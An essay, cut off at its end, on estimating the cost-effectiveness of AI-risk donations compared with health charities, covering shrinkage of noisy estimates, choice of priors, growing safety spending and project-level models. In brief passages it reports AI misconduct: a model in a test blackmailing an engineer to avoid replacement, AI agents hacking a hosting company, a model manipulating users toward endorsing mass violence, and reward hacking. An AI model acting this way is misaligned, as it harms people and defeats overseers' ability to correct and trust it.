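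AI risk looks a lot like a speculative charity. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much less uncertain. However, the simulation assumes that speculative charities' true effects vary no more than other charities' do. If their true effects varied four times as much, as their errors do, their estimates would deserve just as much trust as the others, because titotal's correction depends on the ratio between the spread of errors and the spread of true effects.

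### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together and give to whatever scores highest. Some of them had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since saving humanity is worth so much that almost any chance of success would be enough.

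Karnofsky compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled this problem with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

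Charities don't have review counts, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general version. If the prior and the error are both normally distributed, the best estimate is an average of the prior and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

Karnofsky applied the result to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The stranger claims that paying is worth *X*, but the error in that claim also has a standard deviation of *X*. After the adjustment, paying is worth *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so larger threats give less reason to pay.

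This also shows why a flat discount is a poor substitute for shrinkage. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that the stranger's claim is worthless divides its expected value by only 10,000, and the stranger can cancel that by adding four zeros to the number of victims. The right discount depends on how noisy the claim is and how far it lies from the prior.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make such adjustments well with an explicit formula. He mostly used the mathematics to justify preferring good evidence over high scores. Several readers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, pointed out that his argument is compatible with maximising expected value, because it shows only that the raw estimate isn't the expected value.

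### A worked example

Like 80,000 Hours' scores, this example uses a logarithmic scale. Let GiveWell's top charities be 0, so that a project ten times better is 1 and a project ten times worse is −1. Then:

> posterior = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)
>
> *w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The posterior is the belief that results from combining the prior with the estimate, and *w* is the weight the estimate should get. Suppose projects in general centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Then about two-thirds of them are between 1% and 100% as good as GiveWell's charities.

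The errors, in orders of magnitude, are also assumptions. The error for the health charity is 0.3, a factor of two in either direction. For AI, it is 1.5 (a factor of about 30) when only living people count and 3 (a factor of a thousand) when future people count too.

AI's margin of 41 is 1.61 on this scale, 2.61 above the prior mean. The estimate's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.25), or 0.31, so the posterior is −1 + 0.31 × 2.61, or about −0.20. Converting back to an ordinary multiple makes AI 0.64 times as good as GiveWell.

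| | Raw estimate | Error | Weight | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health charity | 1 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| AI, living people only | 41 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| AI, with future people | 50 million | 3 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 8.1 |

AI no longer ranks first by median estimate, whether or not future people are included. It ranks first again by mean estimate, with a margin of about 3.9 for living people and 7.8 with future people included.

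The two columns differ because the scale is logarithmic. A project that turns out one unit better than expected does ten times as much good, a gain of 900%, while one that turns out one unit worse loses 90%. The larger gains pull the mean above the median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty that remains. For a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), the mean is the median times *e*^(2.65*v*), where *v* is the posterior variance on the log10 scale. The mean is 1.24 times the median for the health charity, but for AI it is 6.3 times the median in the living-people version and 10.9 times in the long-run one.

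So AI has only about a 45% chance of being better than the health charity for people alive now, but it is four times as good on average. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the best tenth of possibilities. As the two-worlds example showed, the mean is the right figure for a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation. A critic who shrinks the estimate and then quotes the median has applied two corrections, and in this example AI ranks second because of the median, not the shrinking.

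### The prior can decide the answer in advance

AI recovers in the last column, but the assumed prior guarantees that it stays ahead of the health charity. That prior has a median of a tenth of GiveWell but a mean of 1.4 times GiveWell, so a project about which the donor knows nothing would beat the best health charities on average. AI's posterior mean always lies between 1.4 and the raw estimate, so no amount of error in the estimate could put it behind the health charity.

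The result changes if good projects are rarer.

| Prior median, relative to GiveWell | Prior standard deviation | Health charity, mean | AI, living people, mean | AI, future people, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 1.03 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, work on AI risk does about half as much good as the health charity, even when we compare means and assume that 10^16 future lives are at stake. If the median stays at a tenth of GiveWell's, the two tie at a standard deviation of about 0.7.

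A standard deviation of 1 implies that one project in six beats GiveWell's top charities and one in 44 is at least ten times better. That is hard to believe of charities in general, though less so of ones that a careful donor would shortlist. At 0.5, only one project in about 30,000 is at least ten times better, which seems too pessimistic given how much good a few vaccines and crop varieties have done. At 0.7, where the tie occurs, the figure is about one in 500. I wouldn't expect well-informed people to agree on whether the true standard deviation is above or below 0.7.

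The lognormal form also leaves out projects that do nothing or do harm. Ord raised this problem for health programmes, some of which do harm. It matters more for AI, since safety research could help developers build dangerous systems sooner. If there were a 25% chance that the AI work did harm as large as its expected benefit, the 4.0 in the first row would fall to 2.0. At about 37%, AI and the health charity would be equal.

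### Thin tails and fat tails

The standard deviation describes the bulk of projects, but AI's estimate is far outside the bulk, where the shape of the distribution matters more. In a Pareto distribution, each doubling of impact makes projects rarer by the same factor. In a lognormal distribution, that factor grows with each doubling, so extreme projects become rare much faster than in the Pareto, which has the fatter tail.

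In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) tried both shapes of prior on four rough estimates. He measured everything relative to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, and put GiveDirectly at the median of the prior. The errors were 0.3 for malaria nets, 0.8 for campaigns that press companies to treat animals better, and 2.0 for AI safety. His raw estimate for AI safety was 10^40 because it included a vast future.

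| Prior | Malaria nets | Animal campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw estimate) | 11 | 20,000 | 10^40 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1 | 9.0 | 419 | 10^8 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1.5 | 10 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 7.7 | 186 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3 × 10^34 |

AI comes first in every row, but in the five rows that apply a prior its lead over the animal campaigns runs from a factor of 14 to a factor of about 10^31. The choice of prior hardly affects the nets, which have good evidence behind them. (Dickens calls all these figures expected values, but the lognormal ones match the formula for the median. The means would be somewhat higher, about 420 for AI in the first lognormal row, without changing the order.)

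Dickens had two pieces of evidence about the prior's shape and thought neither was strong. The first was a list of cost-effectiveness estimates that looked roughly lognormal, but it was short and covered only health programmes that someone had thought worth studying. The second was a theoretical argument that if an action's effects multiply as they spread, their total should be approximately lognormal.

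Dickens relied heavily on his intuitions about the answers to choose a prior. He would have traded $1 to the nets charity for perhaps $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly, and a standard deviation of 0.5 gave roughly that ratio. He rejected the Pareto distribution because even the thinnest-tailed version he tried made $1 for AI safety worth $94 quadrillion in cash transfers, which he found implausible. He admitted that choosing a prior this way begs the question a bit. It is a sensible way to calibrate a model for nets and cash, where he had some sense of the right answer, but for AI it means he chose the prior that removed a huge result because he already disbelieved that result.

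Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, objected in the comments on Dickens's post that a model with a fixed prior has no way to correct that prior if it is wrong. Geology and astronomy give good evidence that the Earth is old, that it will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that the resources beyond it are immense. But a thin-tailed prior implies, almost regardless of the evidence, that either the future is small or we can't affect it. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument".

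He suggested mixing several priors and letting the evidence change their weights. Dickens agreed that a mixture of 90% lognormal and 10% Pareto would give far more credence to high estimates. A simple weighted average of Dickens's own results, 225 for the lognormal and 94 quadrillion for the Pareto, is about 9 quadrillion, and the lognormal result adds almost nothing to it.

A donor could instead shrink the uncertain parts of the estimate separately. Uncertainty about how much risk $100 million removes is a reason to discount the money's effect, but it isn't evidence about how many people will live in the future. If the donor multiplies AI's shrunken value of 4.0 for living people by the ratio of 10^16 future lives to 8.2 billion living ones (about 1.2 million), AI's margin over the health charity is nearly five million. Shrinking the whole long-run estimate at once left a margin of less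 than eight.

I think the separate approach is closer to right, since it doesn't treat a risk as harder to prevent merely because more people depend on preventing it. But it treats 10^16 as a reliable average, and that number is also a guess. Karnofsky's experience is another reason not to be too generous to any of the parts, because the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it tended to find.

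### Which projects belong in the prior

A prior has to describe some group of projects, and people can disagree about which group to use. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending. He noted that nobody had the figures for any of these groups.

David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the estimated cost of saving a life through a typical charity depends on how widely charities vary in cost-effectiveness. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved came from the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500.

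Dickens considered giving each cause its own prior. People with power care less about animals and future generations than about living humans, so animals and future generations may be easier to help. He tentatively set the prior median for far-future humans and farmed animals at ten times the median for the global poor. Multiplying AI's prior median by ten in the worked example raises its posterior mean for living people from 4.0 to about 20.

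Shulman thought this inconsistent. Neglect by the powerful is one kind of evidence about how much good a project does, and the model would leave it undiscounted while heavily discounting every other kind. The model could also count neglect twice, because the raw estimate for AI already reflects how little people spend on the problem.

A donor could instead use a reference class for the danger itself, such as past wars, famines and epidemics. Suppose five disasters a century each kill at least 10 million people. Killing all 8.2 billion people would take a disaster 820 times as large. If death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, one in 820 of these disasters is that large, and the risk is about 0.6% a century. If the exponent is 2, one in 670,000 is that large, and the risk is below 0.001% a century. Replacing the baseline's 10% with these figures would make AI's margin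 about 2.5 with the first exponent and about 0.003 with the second.

The shape of the tail therefore matters here too, but we can learn little about it from history because no recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone. Past wars and epidemics also didn't involve anything more capable than people, so someone who thinks AI differs in this respect has a reason to give the historical record less weight. They still can't ignore it, because people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times.

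### Setting the error without feedback

The size of the error is no easier to know. Chris Smith, who worked as an analyst at GiveWell, argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the standard remedy needs data most donors don't have. A company that has made hundreds of forecasts and measured the results can work out how noisy its forecasts are, but nobody has a record of predicted and actual results for past attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

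Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" for a proposal that replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure requiring something we don't have. He describes guessing the chance that people will emulate whole brains on computers in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Putting such a number into a formula makes it look better founded than it is. Smith also thinks Karnofsky's approach isn't really Bayesian, because anyone who had a prior in mind could write it down and do the calculation.

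In Dickens's work, for example, AI moved from second place to a clear first because he changed his mind about how uncertain his estimates were. He originally assumed errors of 0.5 for nets, 1 for animal campaigns and 4 for AI. He later reduced them to the values in the table because he had widened them to allow for optimism that the prior already corrected for. With the lognormal prior he preferred, the original errors give about 3.3 for nets, 7.2 for animal campaigns and 4.1 for AI. The revised errors raise AI to 225 and animal campaigns to only 16.

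The method can also lower an estimate in response to good news. Under the prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, AI's posterior mean is 0.33. If new research made the top of AI's 80% range ten times higher and left the bottom unchanged, the central estimate would rise, but the formula would give it less weight because the range is wider. The posterior mean would fall to 0.30, even though the research showed only that the work might achieve more. This happens because the method assumes that errors are symmetric on the log scale, so it treats a wider range as evidence of a less reliable estimate.

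Smith recommends looking at a project through several different models, learning more about the subject, and funding work whose results one can observe soon, but he doesn't offer a better formula. Malaria nets do well by this standard because randomised trials, national death rates and the known effects of insecticide on mosquitoes all suggest that they work. AI risk does worse, though some safety research gives quick feedback on intermediate goals, such as whether a technique detects deception in a test.

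Ranking charities by gut feeling instead of a formula doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. As titotal points out, donors who do this still make errors and so tend to pick a charity they have overestimated. But titotal also accepts that a badly chosen correction could make the ranking worse.

An estimate may already include some shrinkage. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't correct explicitly for the optimizer's curse and believes its close scrutiny of programmes reduces the problem. But it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Shrinking that result again at full strength would count the same doubt twice.

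The same could be true of AI. Many researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10% have presumably already allowed for the poor record of doomsday predictions. The claim that $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk has no survey or track record behind it, so few have made a similar allowance there. Most of the shrinkage should therefore apply to that claim.

### When shrinkage changes the order

If two projects share the same prior and have equally noisy estimates, shrinkage brings the estimates closer together but can't reverse their ranking. Suppose AI's raw estimate is ten times biosecurity's, and both have a standard error of 1.5 on a log scale. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, shrinkage cuts AI's lead from tenfold to about twofold.

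Shrinkage can change the ranking only if the leading estimate has a larger error or a less favourable prior. In titotal's simulation, the correct weight was 0.8 for grounded estimates and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high as a grounded one to rank equally. This correction raised the share of correct choices from about 30% to about 75%.

This happened to AI in Dickens's fuller model, *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016). The raw estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times that for animal advocacy, but it was much noisier. After shrinkage, the estimates were 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly's cash for animal advocacy and 10,000 times for AI safety. AI moved ahead again only when Dickens raised the prior's standard deviation to three orders of magnitude, which he considered far too wide.

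Most of the value of animal advocacy in the model came from changing how people treat other minds in the far future. Animal advocacy was therefore a long-run bet, like work on AI risk, and the result is less informative about farm animals than it appears. AI still ranked above cash transfers, but the factor of 10,000 overstates its lead. In the model, GiveDirectly's far-future effects were about 1,000 times its direct effects, and counting them would reduce AI's lead to roughly tenfold.

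Shrinkage affects comparisons among catastrophic risks less, because the number of people at stake cancels out, along with any error in it. The errors that matter are specific to each risk, such as misjudging how well a given safety technique or disease-monitoring system works. Biosecurity may have an advantage here, since people have fought epidemics before.

Suppose biosecurity's raw estimate is still a tenth of AI's, but its error is 1.0 while AI's is 1.5. With the wider prior, AI stays ahead, 4.0 to 2.4. With the narrower prior, biosecurity is slightly ahead, 0.36 to 0.33.

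## Counting the safety spending of AI companies and governments

AI risk became a popular cause partly because so few people worked on it. 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020 and counted around 300 people working on them. Critics answer that AI companies now pay for safety research and that governments run institutes to test their models. If the field is ten times as large as a donor assumed, the next dollar probably does about a tenth as much good, and AI's advantage over the health charity drops from 41 times as much good per dollar to about 4 times.

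The critics are right that the field now spends more than the old figures show. But the best-documented growth is in philanthropic funding, which is also the most clearly aimed at reducing AI risk.

### Who spends what

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organisation's giving across all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, so AI safety may receive as much in 2026 as all causes did in 2025.

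Other donors are smaller, but some are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, to September 2025. Longview as a whole directed more than $60 million that year, and its running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million to AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth a little over $1 million. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has also started giving on a large scale. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported its $1 billion pledge in March, but the money covers several causes.

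Government spending is harder to add up. Founders Pledge describes the American and British institutes and the EU AI Office as small teams that need outside experts to fulfil even their basic mandates.

The largest gap in the data is the companies' own safety budgets. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* discloses one small sum, a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 for outside research. There are only guesses about spending on work inside the companies. An undated breakdown on Longterm Wiki gives $300 million a year for technology companies and $100 million for governments. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts spending from all sources at $700 million to $1.25 billion and warns that the total depends heavily on the definition. Both sites belong to the same wiki project,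 so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $351 million | over $1 billion | 2025 disclosed, 2026 its own forecast |
| Longview, all its causes | over $60 million | about $350 million | 2025 disclosed, 2026 estimated from first half |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $29 million (AI only) | $20–40 million (all causes) | 2025 estimated from its grants, 2026 its own plan |
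| Founders Pledge, frontier AI | unknown | over $1 million in first half | disclosed |
| OpenAI Foundation, "AI resilience" | none | about $250 million | estimated |
| Government institutes | perhaps $100 million | unknown | unverified guess |
| Safety work inside AI companies | perhaps $300 million | unknown | unverified guess |

The philanthropic rows add up to about $440 million for 2025 and $1.6 billion for 2026, but these totals overstate annual spending on AI risk. Longview also funds work on nuclear weapons, and the OpenAI Foundation's category includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Many of the grants also run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. If the average commitment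 lasts two years, the 2026 commitments fund about $800 million of work a year.

That is still sixteen times the $50 million of 2020, before anyone adds a dollar from a company or a government.

### Why a larger field makes the next dollar worth less

A common assumption about how quickly the next dollar loses value as a field grows is that returns are logarithmic:

> progress = *k* × ln(spending)
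>
> progress from one more dollar = *k* ÷ spending

The constant *k* reflects how tractable the problem is, and the second line is the derivative of the first. Each doubling of the budget achieves the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

If the baseline guess that $100 million removes 0.1% of the risk applies to a field that spends $200 million a year, then AI's margin over the health charity is $8.2 billion divided by the field's actual annual spending on relevant work.

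| Relevant spending per year | Margin | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 41 | $122 |
| $560 million | 15 | $341 |
| $800 million | 10 | $488 |
| $1.6 billion | 5.1 | $976 |
| $2 billion | 4.1 | $1,220 |
| $8.2 billion | 1 | $5,000 |

The $560 million row is for a donor who finds another $1.8 billion of safety spending but considers only a fifth of it relevant, which cuts the margin by a factor of 2.8 instead of ten. The $800 million row uses the annual philanthropic estimate for 2026 and leaves out companies and governments, but its margin is even lower. A donor who excludes all company spending therefore still has to accept most of this correction.

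These figures apply to small additions. A $100 million grant enlarges a $200 million field by half, so it uses up some of the best opportunities. The ratio of ln(1.5) to ln(1.05) is 8.3, so the whole grant does 8.3 times less in the $2 billion field than in the $200 million field, which leaves a margin of 4.9.

Nobody has measured whether returns to AI safety are logarithmic. Tenfold growth in spending leaves a margin of 13 if the value of the next dollar falls with the square root of spending, but only 1.3 if it falls with spending to the power of 1.5. Returns can also rise for a while in a young field, because early spending helps train people who can be hired later.

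The guess about tractability matters more than the shape of the curve. With the baseline's numbers, growth from $200 million to $2 billion would remove only 0.46% of the risk, taking it from 10% to about 9.95%. Someone who thinks the same growth would cut the risk to 9% assumes the problem is much more tractable. Under logarithmic returns, the next $100 million would then remove about 0.22% of the risk even in the $2 billion field, for a margin of 89. The baseline's tractability figure implies that nearly all of the $2 billion would be useless, so keeping it while updating the budget in the formula makes sense only for someone who believes that.

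The correction is only for donors whose estimate dates from when the field was small. Donors who arrived at 0.1% by asking what $100 million could buy in 2026 have already allowed for today's crowding, so they shouldn't apply it.

### What counts as safety work

80,000 Hours counts only money intended to solve the problem. This rule is easy to apply, but it can miss spending that affects what a donor can achieve. A security team may intend only to protect its employer's property, but its work also makes a dangerous model harder to steal. The value of the next dollar depends on whether someone has already done the work, whatever their motive.

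The same test excludes a lot of company spending. When a company builds a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing, donors worried about extinction still have just as many opportunities to fund. Suppose a company spends $600 million on this kind of product safety, $300 million on security and $100 million on research into losing control of AI. If we count 5%, 25% and 100% of these amounts respectively, $205 million of the $1 billion is relevant, about a fifth. These weights are guesses, and doubling the one for security would add $75 million.

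The hardest case is the training that makes models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Companies would pay for it even if they did not fear catastrophe, because it is central to the product. Some people expect it to prevent most of the danger, since a model that reliably does what its developers want would not seize power. If they are right, company spending is highly relevant, and philanthropists are entering a field that is already well funded.

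In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to doubt that spending on obedience reliably makes models more obedient. Developers can reward only behaviour that looks good to them, and a model can learn to look good without being safe. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, extensively to be honest and not to harm people. In a test, the model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. By Todd's account, it blackmailed the engineer in 90% of cases. The example shows that spending on obedience doesn't always produce matching progress, though it doesn't show that more training of the same kind would fail.

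A 10% risk estimate already allows for everything companies are likely to do, so it measures the risk that remains after their work. Someone might cite this in defense of the small spending figure. But neglectedness depends on whether companies have already taken the low-cost ways of reducing the remaining risk, which the estimate doesn't show.

Companies' safety work counts for less when they keep it secret, because a problem that one company has solved privately is still open for everyone else to work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) criticises researchers for neglecting what happens once people use AI systems, including persuasion and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. It warns that this neglect leaves essential safeguards to separate corporate efforts and limits the spread of knowledge.

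Philanthropic totals need the same scrutiny. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years to put human interests first as AI spreads into daily life. Counting all of it as AI safety spending would add $100 million a year to the total, although much of it may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

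### Whether company work replaces outside work

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, up to a point. If donors pay for the same research, companies can use the results and spend less themselves. If each donated dollar leads companies to cut 80 cents of equally useful work, AI's margin over the health charity in the $800 million field falls from 10 to 2. AI loses its lead when the cut reaches about 90 cents. If companies spend the savings on making their models more powerful, the donation could do harm.

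This worry has grown since OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident gives every developer a commercial reason to buy better monitoring, and donations are poorly spent on research that a company is likely to do within months. Developers have less reason to pay for research that may take many years to help them, or for campaigns in favour of laws that would restrict them.

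Outside work can also make companies do more. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tested whether leading models would try to persuade people of terrible things. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Company and outside work were complements in this case, because FAR.AI could not retrain the model and Google did so only after FAR.AI had shown the problem.

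A donor therefore can't use a single replacement rate for the whole field. The 80-cent rate seems plausible for routine monitoring tools but much too high for independent testing, since a company's own tests can't reassure people who don't trust the company.

### Whether spending on capabilities enlarges the problem

The firms that pay for safety research spend far more on making AI more powerful. EA Crux Project puts the ratio of capabilities to safety spending at 100 or 150 to one. This ratio doesn't appear in the formula for good per dollar, though people often cite such ratios as evidence of neglect. Safety spending of $2 billion uses up the same opportunities whether capabilities spending is $100 billion or $500 billion.

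Capabilities spending affects the estimate through the other two factors. It may raise the probability of catastrophe, and it may make the problem less tractable by leaving safety researchers less time. Each effect should be counted only once. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% because companies are racing to build powerful systems has already counted the race, and shouldn't also count the companies' safety spending as zero because of it.

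More capable systems could also help with safety research. Todd describes the hope that each generation of aligned AI will help researchers make the next one safe. He calls this plan scary but thinks it is the best available if development continues.

### Donations that have not arrived

Far more money may be coming. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. By June the company was valued at $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). If the cofounders' stakes hadn't changed, their pledges were then worth about $96 billion.

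Other employees may give too. On an effective altruism forum, akrolsmir estimated that they would donate $90 million a year, or $180 million to $360 million with the company's matching contributions. The estimate used a valuation of $60 billion and assumed, among other things, that 20% of employees would donate 20% of their holdings. Scaling the $90 million to the June valuation gives about $1.4 billion a year before matching.

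None of this money is guaranteed. Anthropic's value could fall, and Transformer notes that very rich people often give little at first. Some evaluators might refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models, already refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. The donors may also prefer other causes. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities for wild animals are among those that could benefit.

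A donor still shouldn't ignore the cofounders' $96 billion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it materialises, and that a third of it would then go to AI risk over ten years, adding $3.2 billion a year to today's $800 million. The margin is 10.3 if the money never comes and 2.1 if it does, so the expected margin is 6.2. Adding the average gain of $1.6 billion a year to today's spending would instead give a margin of 3.4, which makes AI look more crowded than it should because it treats the discounted windfall as certain.

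Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, argued in December 2025 that expected donations from Anthropic staff make other people's money more valuable now, as Transformer recounts. Early grants give organisations time to hire and plan, so they can use later grants well. Coefficient Giving gives the same reason for expanding before any windfall arrives. But if a rich donor would have funded a project in 2028 anyway, funding it in 2026 only starts it two years earlier. Those two years matter much more to someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 than to someone who expects it in 2060.

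### Rivals have grown too

Other causes need a matching correction, except for the health charity, because GiveWell already estimates what the next dollar would do. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, compared with roughly sixfold for AI. If both fields as a whole had grown at those rates, a tenfold lead for AI over biosecurity would shrink only to about eightfold.

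If we count company spending on AI safety, we should also count government and industry spending on pandemics, which 80,000 Hours puts at probably under $10 billion a year. On that broader count, biosecurity could well be more crowded than AI safety.

Farmed animals gain more from the correction. Staff at AI companies could enlarge the philanthropic budget for fighting factory farming, but so far it hasn't grown nearly as much as AI safety spending. At $2 billion of relevant AI spending, AI stays ahead of the cage-free campaign only for someone who values one human life above getting about 14,000 hens out of cages. Before the correction, that threshold was 1,400 hens. The long-run margin falls from fifty million to five million, which still leaves AI far ahead.

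### Who has revised the neglectedness of AI risk

80,000 Hours has raised its estimate of how many people work on the most important risks from advanced AI from about 300 in its older profile to "a few thousand", in a passage Sulzhenko quotes in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*. Its ranking of the problem has changed less. The roughly tenfold increase in people would lower the problem's score by two points on its old neglectedness scale. Spending has grown faster than the number of people, partly because research now needs more computing power and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries. If progress depends mainly on the number of good researchers, spending totals overstate how crowded the field has become.

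Todd agrees that AI risks have become less neglected and suggests looking for stranger problems that resemble AI safety in 2015. He still thinks work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as valuable as work on the best global health programmes, partly because AI risks receive less than 1% of the investment that global health does. That holds even under the higher estimates of AI safety spending, since 1% of the $300 billion spent on global health each year is $3 billion. But comparing total budgets is little help in judging a health charity that can save a life with its next $5,000. Todd's factor of 100 is also well above every margin in the table, including the uncorrected one.

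Some AI risks are also more neglected than others. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI systems, and that only tens of people work directly on preventing someone from using AI to concentrate power.

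## Scoring specific projects instead of the whole problem

A donor gives to a particular research group, fellowship or campaign, not to "AI risk" as a whole. AI's margin of 41 over the health charity is for an average $100 million of spending, and the project asking for money may be far from average. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* illustrates this with individual professionals, measuring their work in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If a tenth of the people in the field do 90% of the good, as the post assumes, the average professional averts 286 microdooms and the median professional only 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is below the average.

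If AI projects varied in the same way around a margin of 41, the median project would have a margin of about 4.4, and one at the 10th percentile about 2. Both would still beat the health charity, but only because the model includes no useless or harmful projects. If it included them, AI could still rank first as a cause even if many of its projects did less good per dollar than malaria nets.

A donor who spread money evenly over every project would still get the average, unless the best projects already have all the money they can use.

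### What a project estimate needs

> good per dollar = chance of any effect × (chance it helps × benefit − chance it harms × damage) × share that would not have happened anyway ÷ cost

The two chances in brackets assume that the project has some effect. Suppose a lab wants $10 million to develop a test for deception in AI models, and the test has a 5% chance of changing anything. If it does change something, it has an 80% chance of averting 400 microdooms and a 20% chance of adding 200, perhaps by giving companies false confidence. There is also a 50% chance that someone else would have developed the same test in time.

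> 0.05 × (0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200) × 0.5 = 7 microdooms

That is 0.7 microdooms per million dollars. The baseline is one per million, so the margin falls from 41 for the baseline to about 29 for this project. If the chance that someone else would have developed the test is 90% instead of 50%, the margin drops to about 6.

### A project that almost always does nothing

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model in 2023 that compares projects across global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the model runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn from those ranges. Each simulation randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, so users can see how often the money is wasted. A simpler model would account for a 30% chance of failure by cutting every result by 30%, which would not show this.

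One of its templates is an "AI misalignment megaproject" costing roughly $8 billion to $28 billion. By default, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, that effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and the harm would be 30% as large as the benefit. The chance of doing good is therefore 70% of 2.7%, or about 1.9%.

Users who ran these defaults found that the project made no difference in over 99.6% of simulations. This is higher than 97.3% because lowering the risk of extinction changes the outcome only in simulations where humanity survives but would have died out without the project.

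A 2.7% chance of any effect seems low for such a large budget, and several readers objected. Rethink Priorities replied that if alignment is very hard, no amount of money may solve it, and if it is easy, the money probably isn't needed. Between those extremes, someone still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. That reasoning is sensible, but the 2.7% default is still a guess. The template for a small AI project had a slightly higher chance of an effect, 3.6%. A reader pointed out that this was backwards, and the modellers agreed and planned to change it.

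The model measures results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. Users reported these averages from the default settings:

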